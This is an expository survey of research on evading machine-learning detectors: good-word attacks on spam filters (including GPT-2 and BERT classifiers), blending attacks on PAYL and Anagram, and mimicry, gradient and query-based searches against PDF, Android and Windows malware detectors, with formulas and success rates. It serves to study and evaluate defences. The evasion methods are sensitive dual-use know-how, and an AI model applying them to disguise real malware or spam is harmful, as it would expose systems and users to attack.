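Only half of the spam had added good words, so naive Bayes, with a recall of 0.500, must have missed nearly all of those messages if it still caught the rest. Cutting each message in half worked less well because a long enough list of good words can outweigh the spam in both halves. Spreading the good words through the message reduced this method's recall further, to 0.506.

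However, the grouped filter caught slightly less spam than logistic regression when there was no attack. Jorgensen and colleagues also tried the simplest way to make a filter immune to good words, which is to ignore them. Logistic regression trained only on words typical of spam was unaffected by the attack, but it never caught more than 72% of the spam, because good words are useful evidence.

The main attacker in Jorgensen and colleagues' experiments drew on a list of 1,000 good words without knowing which 500 features the filter used, and only about a tenth of the added words affected the score. In a harsher test, the attacker knew the training data and the features, and added every useful good word to every spam message. The three ordinary filters then caught 3% to 6% of the spam. The grouped filter caught 74%, but almost a quarter of the email it blocked was legitimate. They considered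 all the filters defeated for practical purposes, but noted that no real spammer would know so much. They left out spammers who disguise the spam words, for example by misspelling them, even though the grouped filter depends on recognising those words.

### Newer spam filters

Later filters read words in order instead of just adding up their weights. Tang and Li (2025), in *An Investigation of Large Language Models and Their Vulnerabilities in Spam Detection*, trained two language models, GPT-2 and BERT, as spam filters and attacked them with 11 to 23 good words chosen to fool a linear filter. Both models missed all of the spam when the words were at the start of the message, and 27% to 53% of it when the words came after the first sentence. Words at the end of the message made little difference.

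Tang and Li attribute this to how language models use earlier text to interpret what follows. A simpler explanation is that their models read only the first 32 tokens (word fragments) of each message. Good words at the start would push most of the spam past that limit, and good words at the end would usually go unread. These filters were easy to evade, but this may be weak evidence about language models that read the whole email.

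Jorgensen and colleagues had seen a similar effect in a filter that checks whether a message compresses better with a model of spam or with a model of legitimate email. The filter resisted good words fairly well at its default setting, which read only the first 2,500 bytes of each message. The simulated attack put the good words at the end, so many of them were cut off. When the filter read up to 10,000 bytes, its recall under the strongest attack fell to 0.627.

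Hotoğlu, Sen and Can (2025), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters*, note that most earlier studies concerned adding good words to spam. They instead changed the words that give spam away, and tested this on six neural networks and three collections of email. On one collection, the network that did worst was an LSTM, whose accuracy fell from 98.6% to 55.4% when they replaced the most incriminating words with a marker for an unknown word. Replacing words with synonyms reduced it only to 96.3%, partly because many of the words had no synonym. The larger drop may overstate the danger, since a message without its most incriminating words may no longer work as an advertisement.

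### Byte frequencies and the blending attack

Wang and Stolfo designed PAYL to detect new worms, programs that spread by themselves from computer to computer (*Anomalous Payload-Based Network Intrusion Detection*, 2004). Like the system-call monitors that Wagner and Soto studied, it learns only from normal activity, in this case the traffic arriving at a network.

PAYL looks at the payload of each packet, meaning the content that the packet carries, and counts how often each of the 256 possible byte values occurs. During training, it records the average frequency *m*ᵢ and standard deviation σᵢ of each value, separately for each network service and packet length. It then scores a new packet by its distance from normal:

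distance = Σ |*x*ᵢ − *m*ᵢ| / (σᵢ + α), over all byte values *i*

Here *x*ᵢ is the frequency of value *i* in the new packet, and α is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If a value normally makes up 2% of a packet, with a standard deviation of 0.5%, and makes up 4% of the new packet, it adds about 4 points to the packet's total. PAYL raises an alarm when the total exceeds a threshold. In one test on web traffic, it was nearly 100% accurate with a false positive rate of 0.1%.

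Wang and Stolfo described the method as "indeed resistant to mimicry attack". They argued that an attacker would not know what normal traffic to the target looked like and would have to monitor it for a long time to find out.

The polymorphic blending attack tested that argument by matching the byte frequencies of normal traffic. Fogla and colleagues assumed that the attacker knows which detector is in use and has already taken over a computer that communicates with the target. The attacker can then observe normal traffic there and build a copy of PAYL's profile. An approximate copy was enough, and it stabilized after 8 to 40 packets, depending on packet length and the version of PAYL.

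"Polymorphic Blending Attacks" tested the blending method with a real attack on a Windows media service, against PAYL, a detector trained on two weeks of web traffic. PAYL caught every sample produced by an existing tool that disguises attacks and pads them to look more normal, even with the threshold set so high that it would flag only one normal packet in 10,000. The blending attack got past PAYL at that threshold and at much lower ones, though lower thresholds forced the attacker to send more data. Even when PAYL was set to flag one normal packet in ten, an attack spread over five packets got through.

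Fogla and colleagues found that a more detailed version of PAYL, which counts pairs of neighbouring bytes, was only marginally more effective. It gave the blended packets higher scores, but normal packets also varied more by this measure, so the threshold had to be higher too. This version also needed far more memory.

Fogla and colleagues proposed several countermeasures. A detector could analyse what the traffic means to the program receiving it, for example by checking whether it contains working code, but this is slower than counting bytes. Several detectors with unrelated features could be combined, so that an attacker would have to evade most of them at once. The defender could also keep part of the design secret by having the detector count pairs of bytes separated by a gap chosen at random during training. An attacker who knew the algorithm would still have to guess the gap. Preliminary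 results were promising, but each additional gap adds to the detector's workload, and they left a full analysis for later.

### Anagram

PAYL's designers accepted the criticism. In 2006, Wang, Parekh and Stolfo, in *Anagram*, wrote that most researchers, themselves included, had rightly suspected that mimicry would defeat PAYL. Their new detector, Anagram, records which short sequences of bytes occur in normal traffic and ignores how often they occur. This is close to the monitor that Forrest and colleagues built for system calls, with bytes in place of calls. The score of a packet is the share of its sequences that never appeared in training:

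score = *N*ₙₑw / *T*

where *N*ₙₑw is the number of unfamiliar sequences and *T* is the total. A packet with 200 sequences, of which 30 are new, scores 0.15.

Anagram ignores how often each byte sequence occurs, and this worked better than counting frequencies. There are about a trillion possible five-byte sequences, so most of those that occur in normal traffic are too rare for a detector to estimate their frequencies reliably. On traffic from a university web server, both approaches could catch all of the test worms and viruses with five-byte sequences, but the version that counted frequencies had a false positive rate of 0.089%, compared with 0.006% for Anagram.

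Anagram also detected the blending attack, which matched the frequencies of single bytes without regard to their order. Wang and colleagues, who designed Anagram, then adapted the attack by padding the packets with text that was normal for the target site. This lowered the scores considerably, but at least 15% to 20% of each packet's sequences still had to carry the attack's own code, and Anagram flagged them. Catching every version raised the false positive rate to about 0.1% in the worst case. The adapted attack did not disguise the code itself. Wang and colleagues acknowledged that an attacker might find a way to make the code resemble normal sequences too, but expected this to be much harder.

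To make mimicry harder, Anagram also divided each packet into parts according to a secret random pattern and used the highest score among the parts. Padding works by diluting the unfamiliar sequences, and an attacker who doesn't know the pattern can't be sure of diluting them in every part. Suppose 50 of a packet's 1,000 sequences are unfamiliar, for a score of 0.05. If all 50 fall into a part with 400 sequences, that part scores 0.125. On average, testing the parts produced about as many false alarms as testing whole packets, though the rate varied more, depending on the pattern.

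Extreme padding remains a problem for Anagram because an attacker could put a single instruction in each packet and fill the rest with normal data. To catch every such packet, Anagram would need a threshold just above zero, and it would then flag 10% to 25% of all traffic. Wang and colleagues argued that Anagram could still be useful at this threshold if it sent suspicious traffic to a closely monitored copy of the server instead of blocking it. Legitimate users would notice only a delay. If the copy is 20% slower and receives a tenth of the traffic, the average response time rises by 2%. But diverting traffic protects the main server only if Anagram diverts every attack, and an attacker who poisoned the training data could make Anagram treat malicious traffic as normal.

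## Experiments on feature vectors

Changing a malicious program can easily break it, so many experiments on malware detectors change only the feature vector. Mimicry suits these experiments because it works on any kind of model. Li and colleagues' survey lists mimicry as one of seven techniques for attacking malware detectors, alongside gradient methods and heuristic search.

### Ways to imitate a benign file

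Smutz and Stavrou built PDFrate, a detector for malicious PDF documents, and tested it against a mimicry attack of their own. Šrndić and Laskov later repeated the test in *Practical Evasion of a Learning-Based Classifier* (2014). The attacker knows which features matter most to the trained detector, and the mean and standard deviation of each among the benign training files. The attack replaces the malware's values for these features with random draws from normal distributions with the same means and standard deviations. If benign files use 10 fonts on average, with a standard deviation of 3, the malware might end up with 8 or 12. Each value is drawn independently, so the result can be a combination that no benign file has.

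Šrndić and Laskov's own attack overwrites every feature the attacker can change with the value from a randomly chosen benign file. It does this separately with 30 different benign files. A classifier on the attacker's computer scores the 30 results, and the attacker submits only the lowest-scoring one to the real detector. The copied values in each result come from a single file, so they occur together in real life.

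Demontis and colleagues' version imitates benign apps in general. From a collection of malicious and benign apps, the attacker estimates a weight for each feature *k*:

*ŵ*ₖ = *p*(feature *k* present | malicious) − *p*(feature *k* present | benign)

The attack then works through the features in order of the size of this difference. If 60% of malicious apps and 10% of benign apps contain a certain function call, its weight is 0.5, and the attack removes it early. If 5% of malicious apps and 45% of benign apps request a certain permission, its weight is −0.4, and the attack adds it next. In the experiments, the attack could add any feature but could not remove anything from an app's manifest. The estimate treats each feature separately, as a naive Bayes spam filter does, so it can differ a good deal from the real detector's weights.

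In their PAD paper, Li and colleagues also copied individual benign apps, but their attacker submitted each imitation to the detector under attack and kept one that got through.

| Version | What the attacker must know | Help from a detector |
|---|---|---|
| Smutz and Stavrou | The most important features and their benign means and standard deviations | None while changing the vector |
| Šrndić and Laskov | Some of the features, and a set of benign files | A substitute picks the best of 30 |
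| Demontis and colleagues | The feature list, and a set of malicious and benign apps | None |
| Li and colleagues (PAD) | The feature list, and a set of benign apps | The target itself shows which imitation succeeds |

These details can decide whether an attack succeeds. *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features* compares the 2014 attack with a stronger version. The stronger version imitates the 30 files that the target classifier rates as most benign, and it discards any altered file that no longer behaves maliciously. The target was a reconstruction of PDFrate, retrained to resist a different attack. The 2014 attack had little effect on it, but the stronger version evaded it most of the time.

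### The attack on PDFrate

PDFrate was an online service that scored any PDF a user submitted. Its model was a random forest of 1,000 decision trees, each of which applied a series of tests to the file's features. The score was the share of trees that classified the file as malicious. The 202 features included the number of fonts, the length of the author's name and the positions of certain keywords.

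Public documents described only 135 of these features. Šrndić and Laskov reimplemented them and found that they could change 68, of which they could increase or decrease 35 and only increase the other 33. They made the changes by adding content that PDF readers ignore but PDFrate counted. The attack algorithms worked on feature vectors, but the researchers submitted a real document to PDFrate each time, and a separate analysis service confirmed that the documents were still malicious.

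Šrndić and Laskov sorted attackers by what the attackers knew about PDFrate. All of them knew the features. Some also knew the training data, or the type of classifier and its settings, or both. For attackers without the training data, they collected a substitute set of the same size, with malicious files from the scanning service VirusTotal and benign ones from web searches. Attackers who did not know the type of classifier practised on a support vector machine instead of a random forest.

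They also tried a gradient attack. A random forest has no useful gradient, because its score jumps when a feature crosses one of the trees' cut-off points, so the attack followed the gradient of the substitute support vector machine. An extra term pulled the vector towards regions where benign files are common, which makes the attack partly a form of mimicry.

Every attack started from the same 100 malicious files, taken from PDFrate's training data. This favoured the detector, which had already learned from those files and gave 97 of them a score of 100% before the attacks. The attacks lowered the median score to between 28% and 42%.

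| What the attacker knew besides the features | Attack | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Mimicry | about 42% |
| Nothing | Gradient | about 34% |
| Type of classifier | Mimicry | 37% |
| Training data | Gradient | about 29% |
| Training data and type of classifier | Mimicry | 28% |

PDFrate's designers had not published a threshold. With a threshold of 50%, at least three quarters of the altered files would have passed as benign in every attack except the mimicry attack in which the attacker knew only the features.

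Knowing only the features let attackers lower the median score by nearly 60 points through mimicry, and also knowing the training data and classifier lowered it by only 14 more. The least informed attackers had to practise on a poor substitute model, a support vector machine trained on the substitute data. It labelled only 61% of PDFrate's training files correctly and classified more than a quarter of the unmodified attack files as benign. The gradient attack against this model still carried over to PDFrate.

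A poor substitute for the classifier misleads attackers about their chances of evading it. When attackers knew the type of classifier but not the training data, their local copy gave the altered files a median score of 18%, while PDFrate gave them 37%. With the real training data, the medians were 29% and 28%.

Šrndić and Laskov concluded that keeping a critical part of the feature set secret may be the only protection for features that an expert has picked because they are easy to compute. They did not test an attacker who lacked the feature list, so their experiment can't show how much secrecy would help. PDFrate was also a convenient target because its designers had documented most of its features and the version under attack was never retrained.

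### A defence for one attack

Smutz and Stavrou had proposed a defence against their own attack, in which the defender alters some of the malicious training files as the attacker would and trains the detector on them. Šrndić and Laskov reproduced this defence on a local copy of PDFrate and, like Smutz and Stavrou, found that it worked well against the random-value attack. It made no difference against Šrndić and Laskov's own mimicry attack, and detection accuracy fell below 10%.

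They then altered the training files with their own mimicry attack instead, and the detector recovered its resistance to that attack. The defence works if the defender correctly guesses the attack in advance, which Šrndić and Laskov considered unrealistic. Lowd and Meek's spam filters were also retrained with the attack already known.

### The 2025 comparison

Jafari and Shameli-Sendi tested mimicry and six gradient attacks on the same Android detectors. They used 23,196 apps from 2011 to 2018, about half of them malicious, and represented each app by 10,000 binary features like those Drebin uses. They left out features that are easy to change, such as package names. They attacked 3,104 malicious test apps, more than their stated 20% test split would contain, and do not explain the difference.

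All four detectors were neural networks. One had no defence. Two, AT-rFGSM and AT-MaxMA, had undergone adversarial training, so they were trained on attacked examples as well as ordinary ones. The fourth was PAD-SMA, the defence from Li and colleagues' PAD paper, which combines adversarial training with an adversary detector. An attack on PAD-SMA counted as successful only if it evaded both the malware detector and the adversary detector.

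The gradient attackers had full knowledge of each detector. Three of the attacks are versions of projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly steps along the gradient and then moves the vector back into the permitted range. They are labelled ℓ₁, ℓ₂ and ℓ∞ after the way each measures the length of a step. The CW attack, named after its inventors Carlini and Wagner, searches for the smallest overall change, and σ-zero searches for a change to as few features as possible.

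Jafari and Shameli-Sendi designed the sixth attack, σ-binary, for features that can only be zero or one. Ideally it would minimise the number of changed features, but a count moves in whole steps and has no useful gradient. The attack therefore replaces the count with a smooth approximation:

Σ δᵢ² / (δᵢ² + σ), over all features *i*

Here δᵢ is the change to feature *i*, and σ is a small constant. If σ is 0.01, a change of 1 adds 0.99 to the sum, and a change of 0.01 adds only about 0.01. The sum is thus close to the number of features that have changed substantially, but a gradient method can still minimise it. The attack minimises this sum together with a penalty for being detected. It then rounds the result to zeros and ones, starting with the largest changes, and stops as soon as the vector evades detection.

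The table gives the attack success rates with no limit on the number of changed features.

| Attack | No defence | AT-rFGSM | AT-MaxMA | PAD-SMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mimicry | 99.81% | 83.92% | 83.09% | 67.20% |
| CW | 100% | 68.36% | 65.37% | 36.82% |
| PGD-ℓ₁ | 100% | 79.96% | 32.76% | 69.14% |
| PGD-ℓ∞ | 100% | 85.47% | 84.09% | 75.52% |
| PGD-ℓ₂ | 100% | 89.21% | 91.75% | 79.90% |
| σ-zero | 100% | 85.95% | 92.56% | 79.64% |
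| σ-binary | 100% | 99.45% | 96.62% | 94.56% |

Mimicry was weaker than the best gradient attack on every detector, with the widest gap, 27 percentage points, on PAD-SMA. But mimicry still got two thirds of the malicious apps past PAD-SMA and more than four fifths past the two adversarially trained networks. These figures are little reassurance to defenders concerned about attackers without access to the model.

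Mimicry also tends to change more features, because an attacker who can't see the model doesn't know which differences matter. Suppose a malicious app lacks 50 features that a benign app has, and adding four of them would change the label. An attacker with the gradient can see roughly which four to add, while a mimicry attacker may copy all 50. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi don't report how many features mimicry changed, but they attribute its weaker result on PAD-SMA to that defence's ability to spot large changes. The median successful σ-binary attack needed 4 changes against the undefended network, 10 against AT-rFGSM, 13 against PAD-SMA and 30 against AT-MaxMA.

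The ranking of defences depends on how many changes the attacker can make. With at most 10 changes, σ-binary evaded AT-MaxMA 23% of the time and PAD-SMA 36% of the time. With no limit, PAD-SMA did slightly better than AT-MaxMA. If every change risks breaking the malware, the results for small numbers of changes may be more realistic.

### Why evaluators keep a gradient-free attack

A fully informed attacker can do everything that a mimicry attacker can, so the best white-box attack should never do worse than mimicry. If a white-box attack does worse, the evaluator has run it badly or chosen the wrong one. In Jafari and Shameli-Sendi's results, mimicry evaded the two adversarially trained networks more often than either CW or PGD-ℓ₁ did. An evaluator who had tried only PGD-ℓ₁ on AT-MaxMA would have reported that the defence stopped two thirds of attacks, although mimicry evaded it 83% of the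 time.

Gradient attacks can fail for reasons that have little to do with the strength of a defence, such as taking too few steps or losing their effect when the attacker rounds a vector of fractions to zeros and ones. Rounding weakens the CW attack badly because it stops close to the detection threshold, where a small change can push the vector back to the malicious side. Mimicry works with zeros and ones from the start and does not depend on the gradient.

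Li and colleagues tested their defence, PAD-SMA, on the same collection of apps against 15 gradient attacks that took its adversary detector into account. PAD-SMA caught at least 83.45% of the malware under each of these attacks, but only 53.68% under a mimicry attack that used 30 benign apps as models. This was an early sign that the defence was weaker than the gradient attacks had suggested.

Jafari and Shameli-Sendi later got PGD-ℓ₂ to evade PAD-SMA 79.90% of the time, compared with about 4% in Li and colleagues' tests. They tuned the attack to each defence, used a better rounding rule, and ran each gradient attack for 10,000 steps, whereas Li and colleagues had run PGD-ℓ₂ for 200. Differences between the two trained copies of PAD-SMA may also have contributed, but a gap this large suggests that the earlier gradient attacks were too weak.

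Mimicry can also expose weaknesses in a detector's features. A gradient attack may stop as soon as the label changes, in a region where few real programs lie, while mimicry keeps moving towards the benign data. Demontis and colleagues compared mimicry with a fully informed attack on Drebin. The informed attack was much more efficient, cutting Drebin's detection rate to 60% by changing only two features. But after many changes, the mimicry vectors had almost the same distribution of features as the benign apps, and a closer one than the informed attack produced. If malicious and benign vectors are nearly identical, no learning algorithm can tell them apart, so the designer has to choose features that are harder to imitate.

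Testing a defence only against mimicry would make it look stronger than it is. In Jafari and Shameli-Sendi's test, PAD-SMA stopped about a third of the mimicry attacks but only about one in twenty of the σ-binary attacks.

Mimicry also succeeds more often when the attacker tries more benign apps. In Li and colleagues' tests, it evaded the undefended network 51% of the time with one benign app, 83% with ten and 93% with thirty. Against PAD-SMA, the figures were 16%, 40% and 46%. If each attempt had an independent 51% chance of success, ten attempts would fail for fewer than one sample in a thousand, but they failed for 17%. Some malware is therefore hard to disguise whichever benign app it imitates, and trying more apps brings diminishing returns. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi do not state how many benign apps they used, so their higher mimicry figures are difficult to compare with these.

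### Vectors that no program matches

Jafari and Shameli-Sendi measured all their success rates on feature vectors. They assume that an approximate procedure from earlier research can turn each altered vector back into a working app, but they did not build or run the apps. Their results show that the detectors would label certain vectors as benign, but an attacker would still need a program that produces one of those vectors.

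In the PDFrate experiments, the feature vector computed by an attack could differ greatly from that of the file actually produced. In one example, Šrndić and Laskov's gradient attack computed a file size of −426,760 bytes. It also gave the author field a length of zero but 11 characters, because the algorithm treated the length and the characters as separate features. The actual file was about 27,000 bytes long and had an 11-character author field. Making the file larger also unintentionally changed features that depend on relative position, which are examples of what Pierazzi and colleagues call side-effect features.

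The mismatch did not protect PDFrate in this case, since files that only roughly matched the planned vectors still received low scores, but it did stop Smutz and Stavrou's attack. When Šrndić and Laskov applied that attack's random values directly to vectors, detection accuracy fell sharply as the attack changed more features. When they made the same changes to real PDF files, the attack was ineffective. Only five of the ten most important features could be changed, and changing those disturbed others.

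The number of changed features is also an unreliable guide to an attack's difficulty, since adding harmless features to a program is much easier than removing essential ones. An attack with 4 changes is therefore not necessarily easier than one with 50.

Li and colleagues turned some of their vectors into apps. They tested 100 malicious apps from the Drebin collection on an emulator, using a tool that triggers random activity. Of the unaltered apps, 89 could be installed and 80 behaved consistently from one run to the next. After the mimicry attack, 89 could still be installed, but only 68 behaved as the originals had. Some of the broken apps checked whether a function's name had changed and raised an error because it had.

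## Experiments on files that must still work

An attacker who alters a real program must check, on each attempt, whether the detector accepts the new file and whether the file still works as malware. Experiments on feature vectors test only whether the detector accepts the input.

An attacker can check privately whether the malware still works, but this is slow, and each query to a detector may expose the attack.

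### Checking that the malware still works

Researchers rely on partial checks of the malware's behaviour. The most direct check is to run each altered file in a sandbox, an isolated virtual machine that records what a program does. *Automatically Evading Classifiers* (Xu, Qi and Evans, 2016) used this method for malicious PDF documents. Xu and colleagues point out that this is easier than detecting malware, because the sandbox only has to confirm one known action. Their PDFs all tried to download more malware, so they recorded the addresses that each original file contacted and required the altered file to contact the same ones.

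Sandbox results vary from run to run. Xu and colleagues ran each original file ten times. On average, a file gave its most common result in 95% of runs, but the least consistent files did so in only half. A sandbox can therefore reject a file that works. Researchers also need malware that does something visible and repeatable, which limits what they can study. Of the 10,980 malicious PDFs in the collection, only 1,414 showed any network activity in the sandbox.

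Running files also takes time. Xu and colleagues could test about 1,000 files an hour on one desktop computer with 16 virtual machines, and these tests took up most of their search time. In *Evading Classifiers by Morphing in the Dark* (Dang, Huang and Chang, 2017), each test took about 45 seconds. Some malware delays its activity when it recognises a virtual machine.

Other researchers skip the sandbox and allow only changes that should not affect what the program does. Demetrio, Biggio and colleagues (2020), in *Functionality-preserving Black-box Optimization of Adversarial Windows Malware*, added only material that the program never runs, and each query in their search took less than a second. This approach depends on the software making those changes correctly. A compromise is to search without a sandbox and then run some of the finished files, but the reported success rate may still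 include files that no longer work.

### The evolutionary search against PDF detectors

Xu and colleagues tested how far an attacker could get with a detector's score but no knowledge of its internals. Their search, modelled on biological evolution, randomly alters copies of a malicious PDF, drops those that no longer work, keeps those with the best scores, and repeats the process.

They tried it on local copies of two detectors. One was a reimplementation of PDFrate, the online service that Šrndić and Laskov had attacked. The other was Hidost, which represents a PDF by the presence or absence of 6,087 paths through the document's internal tree of objects. Hidost's designers had built it to resist evasion. In their own test on 5,000 malicious files, the number Hidost missed rose only from 28 to 30 under what they called the "strongest conceivable mimicry attack".

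For both detectors, the evolutionary search found a working, evasive version of each of the 500 malicious files. It took an average of 16 minutes per file to evade PDFrate and 5 minutes to evade Hidost, even though Hidost had the better record against mimicry.

Hidost's designers tested it against an attacker that could only add features, and they applied the changes to feature vectors instead of real files. The result measured the strength of that one attack, though they took it as evidence about the detector. Xu and colleagues also allowed deletions, which helped, but this doesn't fully explain the difference in results, because 761 of their 2,859 evasive files only added features. The earlier attack had failed to find changes that were available to it. Xu and colleagues cautioned that a detector that withstood their own search might still fail against another attack, including one by a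 patient human.

Xu and colleagues blamed both detectors' weakness on features that had little to do with harm. For example, most of the malicious files in PDFrate's training data contained no fonts, because their makers had no need for visible text. Training therefore made fonts a strong sign of a benign document, although a malicious document can contain them too. They doubted that removing the weakest features would help, since nearly all the features of both detectors were probably open to manipulation. They also doubted that more training data would help, because no dataset can include the malware that future attackers will write.

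For 388 of the 500 originals, files that the search developed against Hidost also evaded PDFrate, but files developed against PDFrate evaded Hidost for only two originals. This is probably because changing a document's structure also changes the counts and positions that PDFrate measures, while changing those counts and positions can leave most of Hidost's features unchanged. An attacker with a copy of Hidost would therefore have had little need to query PDFrate.

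The 500 files were a narrow selection. All of them exploited one of two old vulnerabilities in Adobe's PDF reader, and each was included only if both detectors recognised the unaltered file as malicious. Before the attack, Hidost detected only 502 of the 1,384 files that remained after Xu and colleagues had passed them through their PDF-editing software, while PDFrate detected 1,378. Xu and colleagues also assumed that neither detector would change during the search.

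### When the detector gives only a label

Xu and colleagues thought that hiding the score might make their search infeasible. An attacker who sees only labels can't tell which failed attempt came closest.

Dang and colleagues found a way to rank failed attempts by using the test of the malware as a second source of information. Their attacker makes a series of random changes and records two numbers: *m*, the number of changes after which the malware stops working, and *r*, the number after which the detector accepts the file. The gap between them measures progress:

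*g* = *r* − *m*

Suppose the malware stops working after four changes and the detector accepts the file after six. The gap is 2, and no file in the series both works and evades detection. If the malware instead stops working after five changes and the detector accepts the file after three, the gap is −2, and the file evades detection while it still works. A gap of 2 is closer to success than a gap of 10, so the attacker has a number to reduce even though the detector returns only labels. The method assumes that random changes seldom repair broken malware or make the detector reject a file it had accepted.

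This search also succeeded every time on the same 500 PDFs and two detectors. It was up to 80 times more efficient than making random changes until one worked. Dang and colleagues then made Hidost stricter by lowering its threshold and allowed at most 2,500 queries. Their search evaded this version 62% of the time, while the method they compared it with succeeded 8% of the time.

Dang and colleagues' search did better than Xu and colleagues' evolutionary search, even though only the latter used the detector's scores. Dang and colleagues attributed this partly to their search being guided by both the detector and the test of whether a file still worked as malware, whereas the evolutionary search used that test only to discard broken files. They also argued that if a detector can be evaded, its score must be an unreliable guide to how malicious a file is. Hiding the score is therefore a weak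 defence against an attacker who can test the malware privately. Limiting the number of queries may help more, since 2,500 for a single file would be conspicuous on many services.

### Evasion, queries and file size

A search that adds benign material to a file can often succeed by adding a great deal of it, but a bloated file may look suspicious or be too large to deliver. Demetrio and colleagues made this cost explicit in their work on Windows programs. Their search looks for the changes that minimise

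*F* = (detector's score) + λ × (number of bytes added)

while staying within a limit on queries. The constant λ sets the price of size. If λ is one millionth, adding 400,000 bytes costs 0.4, which is a large part of a score that runs from 0 to 1. If λ is one billionth, the same addition costs 0.0004, and the search almost ignores it.

They attacked two detectors with 500 malicious programs. One was MalConv, the neural network that reads raw bytes. The other combines many decision trees over 2,381 features. I will call it the EMBER detector, after the public dataset used to train it.

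The trade-off between evasion and file size was clearest against the EMBER detector. When the attack was barely penalised for adding size, the detector caught 14% of the altered programs, and the average program grew by 1,227 kilobytes. With a medium penalty it caught 22%, with 643 kilobytes added, and with the highest penalty 57%, with 356 kilobytes added.

When the attacker saw only labels, the EMBER detector caught 31% of the programs after 30 queries and 21% after 500, while the average amount added to each file fell from 1,080 to 830 kilobytes. The main drawback of not seeing scores was therefore larger files. MalConv was easier to evade and caught 4% of the programs after both 30 and 500 queries.

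Demetrio and colleagues attribute the success of attacks that saw only the detector's labels to the added material, which came from benign programs and so resembled the benign class. Adding random bytes instead had almost no effect. They did not run the altered programs, relying on the rule that the added material never executes.

### Android apps

*EvadeDroid* (Bostani and Moonsamy, 2021) assumes an attacker who does not know which features the detector uses. The attack adds code from benign apps to a malicious app and checks the detector's answer, repeating this until the app passes, the attack has used 20 queries, or the app has grown by half.

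The experiments tested the attack with 1,000 malicious apps against five academic detectors: Drebin; Sec-SVM, a hardened version of Drebin that spreads its decision over more features; ADE-MA, an ensemble of neural networks; MaMaDroid, which models the calls between an app's functions; and Opcode-SVM, which uses sequences of instructions. The table gives the evasion rates, with the average number of queries in the first column of results.

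| Detector | Queries (with scores) | Evasion with scores | Evasion with labels | Evasion with labels, random choice of changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin | 3 | 88.9% | 84.5% | 79.7% |
| Sec-SVM | 9 | 85.1% | 82.6% | 78.2% |
| ADE-MA | 2 | 86.0% | 84.4% | 82.7% |
| MaMaDroid | 1 | 94.8% | 94.8% | 94.8% |
| Opcode-SVM | 3 | 79.6% | 74.1% | 66.6% |

When the attacker sees only the detector's labels, the search uses similarity to benign apps in place of the score. It keeps a change only if the app remains at least as similar to some benign app. This is mimicry in the strict sense, because the measure of progress doesn't involve the detector. This search did up to eight percentage points better than choosing changes at random, and access to scores added at most another six. Most of the attack's success therefore came from the stock of benign code, not the search.

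Pierazzi and colleagues' white-box attack, which assumes full knowledge of the detector, still did better. It evaded Drebin 99.6% of the time and Sec-SVM 94.3%, and generally changed fewer features. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026) likewise notes that black-box tools are typically slower and may succeed less often than white-box ones. But files tuned closely to one model may not evade another. When Bostani and Moonsamy trained both detectors on 100,000 apps and attacked Drebin, 58% of EvadeDroid's evasive apps also got past Sec-SVM, compared with 23% for the white-box attack.

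To check that the apps still worked, the researchers took 50 altered apps whose originals ran properly, installed them on an emulator and simulated random use. They also confirmed that the added code never ran. Most of the apps passed, but a few failed because of flaws in the software that inserted the code. The researchers do not report how many failed, and the evasion rates include any apps that would have failed this test.

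Later work has reduced the number of queries further. *REPLICANT* (2026) describes an Android attack that trains against a substitute detector and learns only from labels. With a limit of 20 queries, it needed 7.4 per app on average across all the settings tested, compared with 9.3 for the strongest earlier Android attack.

### A search with a guarantee

The searches described so far are heuristics, with no proof that they will make progress. Rando, Demetrio and colleagues (2024) try to provide one in *A New Formulation for Zeroth-Order Optimization of Adversarial EXEmples in Malware Detection*. Zeroth-order optimisation estimates a gradient from scores alone. If the score is 0.90 at one point and 0.88 after a step of 0.1, the slope in that direction is about −0.2. Their method fixes the amount of added material in advance, treats the material as a list of *d* numbers, and estimates the slope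 in a few random directions at each step.

Their theorem assumes that the score is Lipschitz continuous, meaning that it can't change faster than some fixed rate. In that case, the squared size of the gradient of a smoothed version of the score will on average fall below any chosen ε, after a number of queries of the order

*d*^2.5 / (*h* ε²)

where *h* is the distance between the points compared. This guarantees less than it may appear to. A gradient near zero means that small changes no longer help, which can happen while the detector still flags the file. The bound also covers only the stretches between random restarts, which the method uses to escape such dead ends.

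The assumption that the score changes smoothly is also doubtful for malware. The method has to round its numbers to whole bytes, which makes the score jump, and the score of a detector made of decision trees would jump even without rounding. Rando and colleagues added about 100,000 bytes against MalConv. At that size, *d*^2.5 is about three trillion, before multiplying by constants that depend on the detector, but their experiments allowed only 1,000 queries. The theorem gives a reason for the design of the search, but it can't explain the results.

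In those experiments, on 200 malicious programs, the method evaded MalConv 60% of the time and the EMBER detector 37% of the time. Demetrio and colleagues' earlier method, at its best setting, evaded them 58% and 20% of the time. It added about three to four times as much material but used far fewer queries. Random text, chosen afresh for each query, evaded the EMBER detector 20% of the time, as often as the earlier method did with benign material. This weakens the case that the earlier method worked because the altered programs resembled benign ones, at least against that detector. Rando and colleagues did not run the altered programs either.

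### Smaller changes and chosen disguises

*MiniMal* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) presents an attack that aims to evade detection with as little added material as possible, using only the detector's labels. It first finds an evasive file, then removes whatever it can without losing the evasion. Within 500 queries it evaded MalConv, the EMBER detector and a third model, MalGCG, at least 98.5% of the time. The additions averaged 32% to 39% of the original file's size, while the earlier attacks tested for comparison added about three to four times the original size. With additions capped at the original file's size, the attack still succeeded more than 80% of the time, while the earlier ones averaged less than 15%.

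The researchers checked the files automatically during the search, first for a valid format and then for whether each altered program's control-flow graph, which maps the possible routes through its code, was similar enough to the original's. This check could miss a small change that stopped a program working, so they also ran 100 of the finished files in a sandbox, where the files' behaviour closely matched the originals'. This is better evidence than most studies of Windows programs provide, though it covers a small share of the 2,642 malicious programs they used.

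Demetrio and colleagues suggested that detectors might resist such attacks by using graphs of a program's code, but warned that attackers could probably learn to change those too. *PhantomCall* (2026) supports this warning with an attack on detectors that use a program's function call graph, a map of which functions call which others. The median attack against MalConv and the call-graph detector MalGraph changed a single call.

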